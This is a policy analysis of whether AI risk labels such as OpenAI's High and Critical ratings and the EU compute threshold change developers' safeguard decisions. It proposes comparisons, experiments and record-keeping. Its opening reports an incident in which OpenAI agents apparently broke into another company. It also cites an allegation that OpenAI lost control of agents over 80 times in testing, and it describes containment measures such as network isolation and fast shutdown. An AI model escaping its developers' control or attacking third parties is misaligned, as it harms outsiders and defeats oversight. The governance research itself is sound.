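
OpenAI has given slightly different explanations for the two-week pause. On 18 August, it named both the incident and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it described the pause as following the incident and didn't mention Astra's capabilities as a cause. It hasn't given exact dates for the pause. If the pause began on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it would have ended on 4 August, before OpenAI had said anything about Critical. If it began later, the two causes would overlap.

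The scope of each measure is more informative than its timing. Right after the break-in, OpenAI restricted all frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet, whatever their label. This looks like a response to the incident, and OpenAI has described it that way. It called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was building more isolated test environments in response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

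Incidents don't always have this effect. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the company has announced only a few pauses. The July incident harmed another company and became public, which may be why it had a much larger effect.

The measures of 7 August, such as the extra monitoring, covered Astra in particular. OpenAI gave the possible Critical rating as its reason for requiring the strictest security for work on Astra, and then applied the same security to all other work related to cyberattacks. This is the best evidence from the summer that the classification itself changed what OpenAI did. But staff who had just seen Astra's test results might have tightened the controls that week even if the framework had no Critical rating.

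## Which comparisons could separate label effects from capability effects?

A study of Astra alone can't separate the effect of its Critical rating from the effect of the test results behind it. Analysts need cases where the label differs but capability is the same or nearly the same. They could look for these just above and below a numerical cut-off, among models with similar scores, or before and after a change in the rating rules. They could also create them by assigning labels at random in an experiment.

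### Models on either side of the EU's line

The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is the best place to try a threshold comparison. An analyst would order models by training computation and record a decision for each, such as whether outside testers examined it before release. If nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold, a jump in the decisions there is the effect of the EU's classification, including the legal duties that come with it.

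Most company labels don't allow a comparison of models just above and just below a cutoff, because no number decides the label. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, which covers models that automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". That definition gives no way to measure how far a model falls short. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are numbers, but they don't bind the Safety Advisory Group, so someone with all the scores would have to check whether the chance of a High label rises sharply at them.

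The weakness of a computation line is that a company can plan its training to stop just below it and make up for the missing computation in other ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified, for getting frontier capabilities from a model below the line:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing components of other models
- expanding an existing model
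- letting the model use more computation when it answers.

If companies that want to avoid the class use these techniques, a model just below the line may be more capable than one just above it. Its developer may also be unusually averse to regulation, so the two models would differ in more than the label.

Analysts can check for this by counting the models on each side of 10^25 operations. Suppose 12 models fall between 0.8 and 1 × 10^25 operations and only 3 fall between 1 and 1.25 × 10^25, an equally wide range in proportional terms. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time, so some developers were probably aiming for the lower side. With only five models the check is nearly useless, because even a split of 5 to 0 would happen about 6% of the time.

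Test scores should also be similar just above and just below the threshold, and decisions shouldn't jump at an arbitrary figure where no rule applies, such as 3 × 10^24. 10^26 would be a poor choice for this check because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, an American executive order used that figure.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 24 models above the EU's line of 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and projects about 77 by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 51 to 119. But only models near the line are much use for separating label effects from capability effects. If those 77 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, only about 7 would be within 50% of the line.

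Outsiders often have to estimate which side of the line a model is on. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) relies on third-party figures for commercial models, such as 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it is unclear how to count the operations for some types of system. If estimation errors put a fifth of the models near the line on the wrong side, a real jump of 50 percentage points would look like a jump of about 30.

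### Similar scores, different labels

Where there is no numerical threshold, an analyst can pair each labelled model with an unlabelled one that had similar scores on the same tests when the developer made its decision. ChatGPT agent and o3 are the closest pair so far. Matching assumes that reviewers had no important information beyond the scores, such as how good ChatGPT agent was at finding obscure publications.

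One check is to look at decisions that the label shouldn't affect. In the invented example, labelled models got 40 staff-weeks of safeguard work, and an unlabelled model with the same score would have got 14, a difference of 26. Suppose the label concerns biology, but the labelled models also got 8 more staff-weeks of user privacy work. The developer probably had some other reason to take more care with them, perhaps that they sell better. If that reason also added 8 staff-weeks to the biology work, the label accounts for only 18 of the 26.

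Equal amounts of privacy work wouldn't prove that the match was good, because reviewers with private information about a model's knowledge of biology would ask for more biology safeguards but no extra privacy work.

Pairs of models from different companies are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 had a cybersecurity label and Claude Mythos Preview did not, yet Anthropic limited Mythos to selected and vetted partners, mainly to prevent cybercrime, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Mythos had also done better in the simulated network attack, so the comparison doesn't show that labels make companies less careful.

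Mythos may not count as unlabelled. Mondaq notes that Anthropic signed the EU's Code of Practice, and that the guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests measures like staged access and vetted users. Anthropic could have been preparing for the EU's systemic-risk class when it restricted the model. Before calling a model unlabelled, an analyst has to check the legal classes as well as the company's own.

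### Before and after a rule change

When a developer redefines a label, an analyst can use a developer that changed nothing to estimate what would have happened anyway.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which dropped the threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher, looks like a good candidate for such a comparison. An analyst could check whether Anthropic afterwards protected such models less than other companies protected similar ones.

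But the other companies were changing their rules too. Google DeepMind added its Tracked Capability Levels two months later, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August. On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and external release of its models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. During research, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures change how OpenAI protects its models, so comparing its conduct before and after November won't reveal a label effect unless the company also changes which models count as High or Critical.

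Companies also tend to change their rules at the same time as other things change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said its new measures in August were part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable, and not only a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the effects of better models would be mistaken for effects of the new rules.

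Staff may also act before a change is official. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI began introducing isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access while it was still developing Astra. If staff did this because they expected a Critical label, the "before" period already contains part of the label's effect, and a before-and-after comparison will underestimate it.

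Looking at several earlier releases helps with both problems. Suppose the developer that later changed its rules spent 4, 5 and 4 staff-weeks more than the other developer on its last three models before the change, and 20 more on the first model after it. Something probably happened around the time of the change. If the earlier gaps had instead been 5, 10 and 15 staff-weeks, a gap of 20 would only continue the trend.

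A change to the EU's threshold could provide a cleaner case. The Commission can amend the AI Act's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, without a new law (*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). If it raised the threshold to 10^26, models between the two figures would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though the models hadn't changed. Larger models from the same developers would still be subject to the presumption and could serve as the comparison group.

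A change that removes a label would only show how developers respond to losing it. They may keep using classifiers they have already built, so little change in safeguards wouldn't mean that the label had little effect when it was first applied.

### Assigning labels at random

An experiment can avoid most of these problems. Researchers would give reviewers the same test results from borderline models, with a risk label on a random half of the files, and ask which safeguards each model needs. Any difference between the recommendations for labeled and unlabeled files, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the label. No such experiment on AI developers' staff appears to have been published, but there are similar ones on other professionals.

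In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 simplified versions of real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. In one condition, they saw only the application. In another, they also saw an AI system's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three, they saw the application and learned only whether the estimate was above or below a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70, with one cut-off per condition.

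With the cut-off at 50, the specialists made the right decision 74% of the time, compared with about 70% when they had the exact number and 68% when they had no AI estimate. Cut-offs of 30 and 70 gave about the same accuracy as no estimate.

The label at 50 improved decisions even though it contained less information than the number. It probably worked because approving a loan was the right choice whenever repayment was more likely than not, so "above 50" was almost a recommendation to approve. Risk labels on AI models are similar because frameworks link them to safeguards. But in this experiment the label replaced the number, whereas a developer's reviewers normally have both.

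Research on colour-coding comes closer to adding a label to information people already have. A risk matrix is a grid that shows how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, often with colour-coded cells. The Winton Centre, a group at the University of Cambridge that worked on risk communication, found that people's decisions favoured moving a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. *Color and Risk Evaluation*, which cites the published version by Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), warns that the problem may matter most where no clear numerical cut-off separates the categories. Most AI labels lack such a cut-off. This preliminary evidence counts against the idea that AI testers' skill with numbers lets them ignore labels.

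In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied whether a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, demanded bail money from people awaiting trial. Court employees calculated risk scores for everyone but gave the judge the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge asked for no money in 74.4% of those with the scores and 74.8% of those without. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 percentage points.

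This average may hide effects in opposite directions. Imai and colleagues found some signs that the scores made the judge stricter with men rated as risky and more lenient with women. The judge received the scores, the recommendation and details of the person's criminal record together, so the trial can't isolate the effect of a label.

Laypeople may be easier to influence with labels. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarises a 2014 study by Varela and colleagues, in which laypeople seemed more receptive to a score with an interpretive label than to the same result presented as statistics. But in an experiment from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), randomly assigned source labels generally made little difference to how participants rated medical answers.

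The direction of a label may also matter. Scurich and Krauss asked mock jurors whether to keep a sex offender confined after his prison sentence. When an expert adjusted a statistical estimate of his risk, the adjustment affected the jurors' decisions only if it raised the estimate. If people who review AI models behave similarly, a precautionary label on a model with modest scores could lead them to add safeguards, while the absence of a label on a model with alarming scores would do little to reassure them. An AI experiment should therefore include labels both higher and lower than the scores suggest.

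Researchers could vary the label without lying to anyone. A model that scored 60 is above the threshold if the cut-off is 55 and below it if the cut-off is 65, so they could give each cut-off to a third of the reviewers and let the remaining third see only the scores. Three versions of the experiment would help separate the ways in which a label can work:

- If reviewers know that chance decided the cut-off and that no duties follow, the label tells them nothing about danger, and any remaining effect comes from the category itself.
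- If reviewers believe that experts chose the cut-off, the label can also act as information.
- If the label comes with required safeguards, it can also trigger a rule.

The main weakness is that hypothetical recommendations have no consequences for the reviewer, who can recommend a six-month delay without losing any sales. Dreyfuss and Hoong could pay for correct decisions because they knew who had repaid their loans, but nobody knows the correct safeguards for a borderline AI model. Reviewers might also recognise a model from its scores or guess what the experiment is about. Researchers can ask about both afterwards, and check whether reviewers' recommendations resemble those they made in real reviews.

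A developer could run the experiment on real decisions by giving two panels the same test results and randomly choosing one to also learn the label. Each panel would list the safeguards it wants before speaking to the other. The developer would then adopt the stricter list, so the experiment would not weaken any model's safeguards.

Different groups of staff may react differently to a risk label. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* (Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye, 2025) examined whether people with different roles in pretrial cases perceive risk differently. An AI experiment should similarly include board members and product managers as well as testers.

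### How many cases would be enough?

Suppose an analyst finds 20 labelled models and 20 unlabelled ones with similar capabilities. The developers added an extra safeguard to 16 of the labelled models (80%) and 10 of the unlabelled ones (50%), a difference of 30 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.143

or 14.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 28 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 58. The label might have made almost no difference, or it might have more than doubled the use of the safeguard.

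The table repeats the calculation for other group sizes. The last column gives the approximate chance of a statistically significant result if the true percentages are 80 and 50.

| Cases in each group | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 to 70 | 28% |
| 20 | 2 to 58 | 51% |
| 40 | 10 to 50 | 82% |
| 200 | 21 to 39 | Over 99% |

With 10 cases in each group, the interval includes zero. Even the result for 20 is less reliable than it looks, because this formula is only approximate for small groups. Fisher's exact test suits small groups better and gives a p-value of about 0.10, so an analyst who used it wouldn't call the difference significant.

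An experiment can produce more data. If 40 reviewers each judged 10 files, half of them with a label, the experiment would produce 200 recommendations with a label and 200 without.

### Why the cases are not independent

These calculations treat every model as a separate decision, but a developer's models share staff, budgets and software. OpenAI built biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent and then extended them to GPT-5, so the two models provide less evidence than two unrelated ones would.

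A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of models per developer and r is the similarity of decisions by the same developer. An r of 0 means they are no more alike than decisions by different developers, and an r of 1 means they are identical. Suppose the 20 labelled models came from four developers and the 20 unlabelled ones from four others, each with five models, and r was 0.3. The divisor would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so each group of 20 would provide about as much information as 9 independent models. The interval would widen to between −12 and 72 points.

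Comparing labelled and unlabelled models from the same developer helps control for that developer's general caution, which would affect both. Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment had a similar advantage, since every loan specialist worked under all five conditions. But if a developer builds one classifier and uses it on five labelled models, the analyst has observed only one decision.

A label can also affect work on a rival's models. In the invented example, the unlabelled model would get 14 staff-weeks of work and the labelled one 40, a difference of 26. Suppose a competitor owns the unlabelled model, sees the label, worries about looking careless and raises its own work to 24 staff-weeks. The analyst will then find a difference of 16 and underestimate the label's effect, because the label influenced both companies.

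A risk label on one company's model could change how safe a rival's unlabelled model is. If the labelled company strengthens its safeguards, the unlabelled model could easily become safer, since Anthropic has committed to trying to match a competitor's better safeguards. The unlabelled model could also become less safe if the labelled company's safeguards are weaker, because OpenAI may lower some of its own in that case.

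Analysts can reduce the problem by using only decisions that the unlabelled model's developer made before the rival announced its label, but this leaves even fewer cases. An experiment can avoid the problem more easily by keeping reviewers from discussing the files with each other.

### What researchers can do now

Outsiders can already use system cards to match models, and can compare public decisions before and after a rule change. With so few models, they will probably detect only very large effects. A good threshold comparison won't be possible until the developers or the Commission share accurate figures for training computation and more models are close to the threshold.

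The experiment on paper is the most promising design researchers could run without a developer's help. They could write realistic files of test results and recruit former AI company staff, outside evaluators and security auditors. Recruiting busy professionals is difficult but possible. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* describes a controlled experiment on risk assessments that included judges with sentencing experience. The AI experiment would show whether a label can change the judgement of people who understand the test results, but not how much OpenAI's or Anthropic's labels changed those companies' decisions.

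Only a developer can run the version with two panels. It would take some staff time for each model, and the results would apply directly to the company's own decisions. But a company that reviews only a few borderline models a year would need many years to collect 40 cases in each group, so several developers would have to use the same procedure and pool their results.

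## What records would those comparisons need?

Developers could pool their cases only if they all recorded the same facts at the same points in their decisions. Most of these facts would take minutes to record at the time but would be very hard to reconstruct a year later. For example, a model's published score is easy to look up, but people may not remember whether the head of product had seen it when she set the release date.

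### What to write down

Each field in the table prevents a particular mistake.

| Field | Mistake an analyst could make without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, both tested and released | Taking an early version's score for the released model's |
| Raw scores, with margins of error | Treating a chance difference as a difference in capability |
| Elicitation effort | Treating extra work by the testers as extra ability in the model |
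| Scores with safeguards on and off | Mistaking a well-guarded model for a weak one |
| The threshold's wording and version on that date | Judging the label by a rule the developer wrote later |
| The label, its reasons and any dissent | Crediting the label with the effect of a finding that the scores leave out |
| Who knew which result, and when | Crediting the label with a decision that came before it |
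| Decisions open and taken on release, access, security, price and further training | Reading "no change" as "no effect" when the developer could no longer change anything |
| Models that nearly received the label | Comparing labelled models with much weaker ones |
| Later changes of label | Treating a label as still in force after the developer withdrew it |

A score means little without a description of the test. OpenAI gave its models o1 and o3 a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave them a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). An analyst who matched the two models on the easier version would have treated them as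 equally capable.

The same is true of elicitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. In one of its invented examples, a model scores 47.3% under ordinary conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more computation and the best of five attempts. If a label applied to scores of 60% or more, the model would get it only if the testers made this extra effort.

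The record needs a model's scores both with and without safeguards, because either can be higher and so one can't be reliably estimated from the other. McCaslin and colleagues note that an OpenAI model did better on two tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because training a version never to refuse had made that version slightly less capable.

The record should include a copy of the threshold's text rather than a link, which may lead to a newer version. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell such weakening from sensible adaptation.

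The records would also need to show how the results were presented to decision-makers. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini outscored them on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. A board member who saw only the original comparison would probably learn more from a risk label than one who also saw the experts' scores. Keeping the slides from the meeting would be enough to show which comparison the board saw.

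A developer has to open a record for every model it tests, before it knows the outcome of the review, so that the records include models that nearly received a label. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how this could work for an imaginary developer, which tests a model at set points, such as after each doubling of effective computation and before giving it new tools, and determines its risk tier each time. This would produce dated scores for many versions of the model, probably including some just below a threshold. Versions of the same model would not count as independent cases, though.

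### The decision before the label

The most useful record is of what the decision-makers would do if they had only the scores. They write this down, with the date and time, before anyone assigns the label. An analyst then compares it with the decision they make after the model is labeled. The early record is an estimate of D(*c*, 0), the treatment the model would have received without the label.

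Each entry has to be specific, such as "20 staff-weeks of safeguard work, release on 6 April, open to all customers", because "strong safeguards" would fit almost any later decision. Reviewers should write their entries alone so that one confident colleague doesn't decide for everyone. Both testers and board members should take part. If the label changes the board members' plans much more than the testers', it is probably informing people who could not interpret the scores.

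OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have to choose safeguards and rate the model's capability in a fixed order. It could list the safeguards it wants and seal the list before deciding whether the model is High.

Social scientists use a similar method called pre-registration, stating how they will interpret their results before they have them. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report what evidence would have changed their conclusion about a model's risk, and whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outsider. Reed and colleagues found no concrete statement of such evidence in any of the three reports they examined. Pre-registration makes it harder to interpret the scores in whatever way gives a convenient label, while the entry made before the label is meant to show what the label then changes.

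Reviewers may guess the label in advance and plan for it. If a rule gives the label to every model that scores 60 or more, a reviewer who sees a score of 62 knows the model will get it. The entry works better when the label depends on judgement, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic, because reviewers are then less sure of the result. It therefore complements threshold comparisons well, since those need a numerical cut-off. Reviewers could also record how likely they think the label is. If those who expect it plan more safeguards than those who don't, the early entries probably already include part of the label's effect.

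Plans can also change between the two decisions for reasons unrelated to the label, such as a safeguard proving harder to build than expected. A comparison with models that nearly received the label helps account for these changes, because their plans can change for the same reasons. Some reviewers will also stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the label's effect look smaller than it is.

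### A completed record

In the earlier invented example, a developer labels models that score 60 or more on a test of hacking ability. Suppose instead that a panel of five decides which models to label, using the score only as a guide. The record for Model B, which scored 62, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Tested on 2 March; the released version had one more week of training to refuse harmful requests |
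| Score | 62, with a 95% interval of 58 to 66, from 10 runs |
| Elicitation | 120 staff hours; same tools and computation as for Model A |
| Score with safeguards on | 41 |
| Threshold | Framework version 2.1: "normally 60 or more, subject to other evidence" |
| Other evidence | Specialists found a hacking skill that the test does not cover |
| Who knew what | Testers had the score on 4 March; the panel had the score and the specialists' finding on 9 March; the board had neither until 16 March |
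| Decisions still open | Release date, access, safeguards and price; training was finished |
| Decision before the label, 10 March | 20 staff-weeks of safeguard work, 8 of them because of the specialists' finding; release on 6 April; open to all customers |
| Label, 12 March | High, by 4 votes to 1; the dissenter thought the score too uncertain |
| Decision after the label, 16 March | 40 staff-weeks, where the framework requires at least 34; release on 4 May; hacking tools for verified users only; price unchanged |
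| Later changes of label | None by 1 September |

Model A, tested a few months earlier, scored 58 with the same margin of error and did not get the label. Early on, the panel entered 8 staff-weeks of safeguard work for it, and the model eventually got 10. Its release was a week late.

An analyst would first check whether the two models are comparable. The 4-point difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 5.7 points, so they may be equally good at the test. The testers put the same effort into both models. The panel was divided over Model B, which suggests the decision could have gone the other way.

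After Model B got its label, planned safeguard work rose from 20 staff-weeks to 40. Model A's rose by 2 without a label, so the analyst attributes the other 18 staff-weeks of Model B's increase to the label. The earlier estimate, which used only the scores and the final amounts of work, was 26. The panel had already planned the extra 8 staff-weeks because of the specialists' finding, but an analyst without the record would have attributed them to the label.

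The record also helps explain how the label worked. Without the label, Model B would have received about 22 staff-weeks, 18 fewer than it did. The framework's minimum of 34 can account for 12 of those 18, leaving at most 6 for the label's effect as information or as a social mark. Model B's release slipped by 28 days and Model A's by 7, so the label seems to have delayed Model B by about three weeks. The label had no visible effect on the price. The record cannot show whether the label would have changed Model B's training, which was already over.

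The estimate of 18 staff-weeks is based on one pair of models. If Model A's safeguard work had risen by 10 staff-weeks because an engineer fell ill, the analyst would have put the label's effect at 10 instead. With records of several unlabelled models, the analyst could subtract their average change. A panel might also relax and cut its plans after deciding against a label, and subtracting that change would make the label's effect look too large.

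### What developers already report

Existing reports contain many of the fields about testing and few of those about decisions.

| Kind of report | Fields it holds | Fields it lacks | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards from spring 2025 | Scores, some margins of error, the label and reasons for it | Full details of elicitation; a dated account of decisions | The public |
| Reports that meet the STREAM standard | Model version, scores, margins of error, elicitation, active safeguards, disagreements, time for review | Who knew which result when; price; later changes of label | The public, except for hazardous details |
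| Model reports under the EU's Code of Practice | Versions, test results, elicitation, risk with and without safeguards, reasons for going ahead, dated updates | Dissent; who knew which result when; price | The EU's AI Office; the public gets at most a summary |
| Transparency reports under SB 53 | Intended uses and restrictions; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Detailed scores, elicitation and dissent, none of which a summary has to include | The public |
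| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Capabilities, safeguards and reasons for going ahead | A decision recorded before the label; a report every few months is too infrequent to date each step | The public, with redactions |
| Anthropic's planned central records | Possibly most fields, if they include decisions about labels | Unclear until Anthropic has built them | Anthropic |

None of these arrangements requires a record of the developer's decision before the label, or a full list of models that nearly received one. Developers publish system cards for some unlabelled models, which made it possible to compare Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4. But if a developer never releases a model, there may be no public record that it nearly received a label.

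Reed and colleagues scored the system cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one card, and the other seven were met by none. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini card fully or partly met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best in the Claude card met 11 of 23. Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies' cards were probably less complete. Cards from 2026 may be better.

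The cards also omitted different information. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. An analyst would struggle to use such reports to match models across companies, even though each of these facts was available somewhere.

STREAM would fix much of this for testing. It requires all the information in one document, so a reader doesn't have to search a benchmark's original paper for the human scores. It also covers some of the decision, including how long staff had to consider the results before release and how the company handled disagreements. But its first version applies only to standard chemical and biological tests and doesn't fully cover trials with human participants, such as the planning trial of Claude Opus 4. It also grades only the reporting, so a company could meet every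 criterion with a badly designed test.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a full record. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. A company that signs the code must explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office normally receives all this by the time the model reaches the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. The company must also describe how it expects later models to differ, which would help an analyst separate work on a model's own safeguards from preparation for its successors.

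The code is weaker on timing. Companies must keep their descriptions of tests for at least ten years and keep track of "key decisions" in their risk management. But they don't have to compile these decisions in one place until the AI Office asks. A summary compiled two years later can't establish what a company's staff intended before they knew the label, unless they wrote it down at the time. The AI Office could ask companies to date each key decision and preserve the original notes. Its powers to request information were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

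California's law gives outsiders less detail. Before deploying a new model, a developer must publish the model's intended uses and restrictions, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and the role of any outside evaluators, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A company could meet this requirement with a few paragraphs, without giving enough detail for anyone to match two models.

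Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why the company went ahead with a model, which they say no other leading developer does in a structured way. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, so they could reveal near misses that system cards leave out. But Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Its policy requires an outside review only if a model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams and Anthropic also considers the report significantly redacted.

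Anthropic has another plan that could matter more, which is to keep "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities". This is one of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans that the company does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic wants AI systems to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI models. Records used this way would need reliable times and names, which an analyst of labels also needs. Anthropic would only have to make sure that they included the panel's decisions as well as technical activity.

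### Keeping dangerous details secret

A sample answer from a model's test might contain part of the instructions for a weapon, and a list of security measures might help a thief get past them. Under STREAM, a developer can leave such details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms this in the report. An analyst of labels would rarely need these details, because comparing decisions takes scores, dates and amounts of work, but not the test questions or the model's answers.

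A developer that considers even the scores too sensitive could deposit the sealed record with an auditor, who would release it to researchers after, say, two years. Meanwhile, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that doesn't reveal its contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to carry out broader outside reviews of its reports. That need not prevent a deposit, because storing a sealed file is much easier than reviewing one.

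Delaying the release of records makes them less dangerous but also less useful. If Anthropic had sealed its records on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 for two years, researchers would get them in May 2027, more than a year after the company replaced the policy behind the label. Researchers could still learn from them whether the label had an effect, but not whether labels work the same way under the new policy.

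### Lawsuits over recorded dissent

Dissent is probably the hardest field to get companies to fill in. Suppose a reviewer writes that a model needs the High label, the majority disagrees, and a criminal later uses the model in an attack. The reviewer's note would be evidence that the company could have foreseen the harm. SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". Stelling and colleagues write that it is still unclear what the law counts as a company violating its own framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise staff to write down as little as possible.

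Depositing the record with an auditor doesn't remove this risk, because a court may order the auditor to hand it over. The law already offers some confidentiality. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and Plural Policy's summary of the bill lists exemptions from the state's public-records law. Such an exemption stops journalists and competitors from requesting a document, but it doesn't by itself protect the company from a subpoena.

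Legislators could go further and prevent plaintiffs from using sealed dissents to prove liability. Reviewers could then write more freely, but the rule would also give more protection to a company that ignored a good warning. A narrower rule might protect each reviewer's notes but not the final decision or the test results, which a court would usually need more.

Companies can reduce the risk themselves by recording the vote and the main argument without names, as in Model B's record. A written dissent can also help a company's defence if it can show that it considered the objection and had a good answer. Even without notes, a serious disagreement may not stay private. SB 53 extended whistleblower protections, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so employees who are worried enough may report the disagreement.

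### Writing for the record

People may give different answers when they know their answers will be studied. To look careful, the panel could have entered 35 staff-weeks for Model B before the label instead of 20, which would have lowered the estimated label effect from 18 to 3. To make the framework look effective, it could have entered 5, which would have raised the estimate to 33.

The company could discourage reviewers from exaggerating or understating the early plan by promising to carry out at least that plan if the model doesn't get the label. Exaggerating would then risk committing colleagues to unnecessary work, and writing too little would risk leaving the model poorly protected. Analysts can also check the entries against records that people are less likely to adjust for appearances, such as budgets and server access settings.

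Keeping a record could change the decisions. A panel that has to say what it would do based on the scores alone may think harder about the scores and rely less on the label. The estimate of the label's effect would then be accurate for companies that keep such records but too low for those that don't.

### The time it takes

Keeping these records would take little staff time compared with the work they describe. If each of the five reviewers spent two hours on Model B and one employee spent two days assembling the file, the total would be 26 hours, less than 2% of the 40 staff-weeks spent on its safeguards. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of STREAM's criteria. They also provide a three-page template.

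Finding those hours before a release may be harder. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers have allowed only hours or days between test results and deployment. Such a company might skip the early entry or fill it in after the panel has met, which would make it worthless. Emergencies are different, and OpenAI was right to tighten security without waiting for the paperwork when it realised that Astra might be Critical. The panel could still have recorded its remaining plans and the measures already in place before the formal designation.
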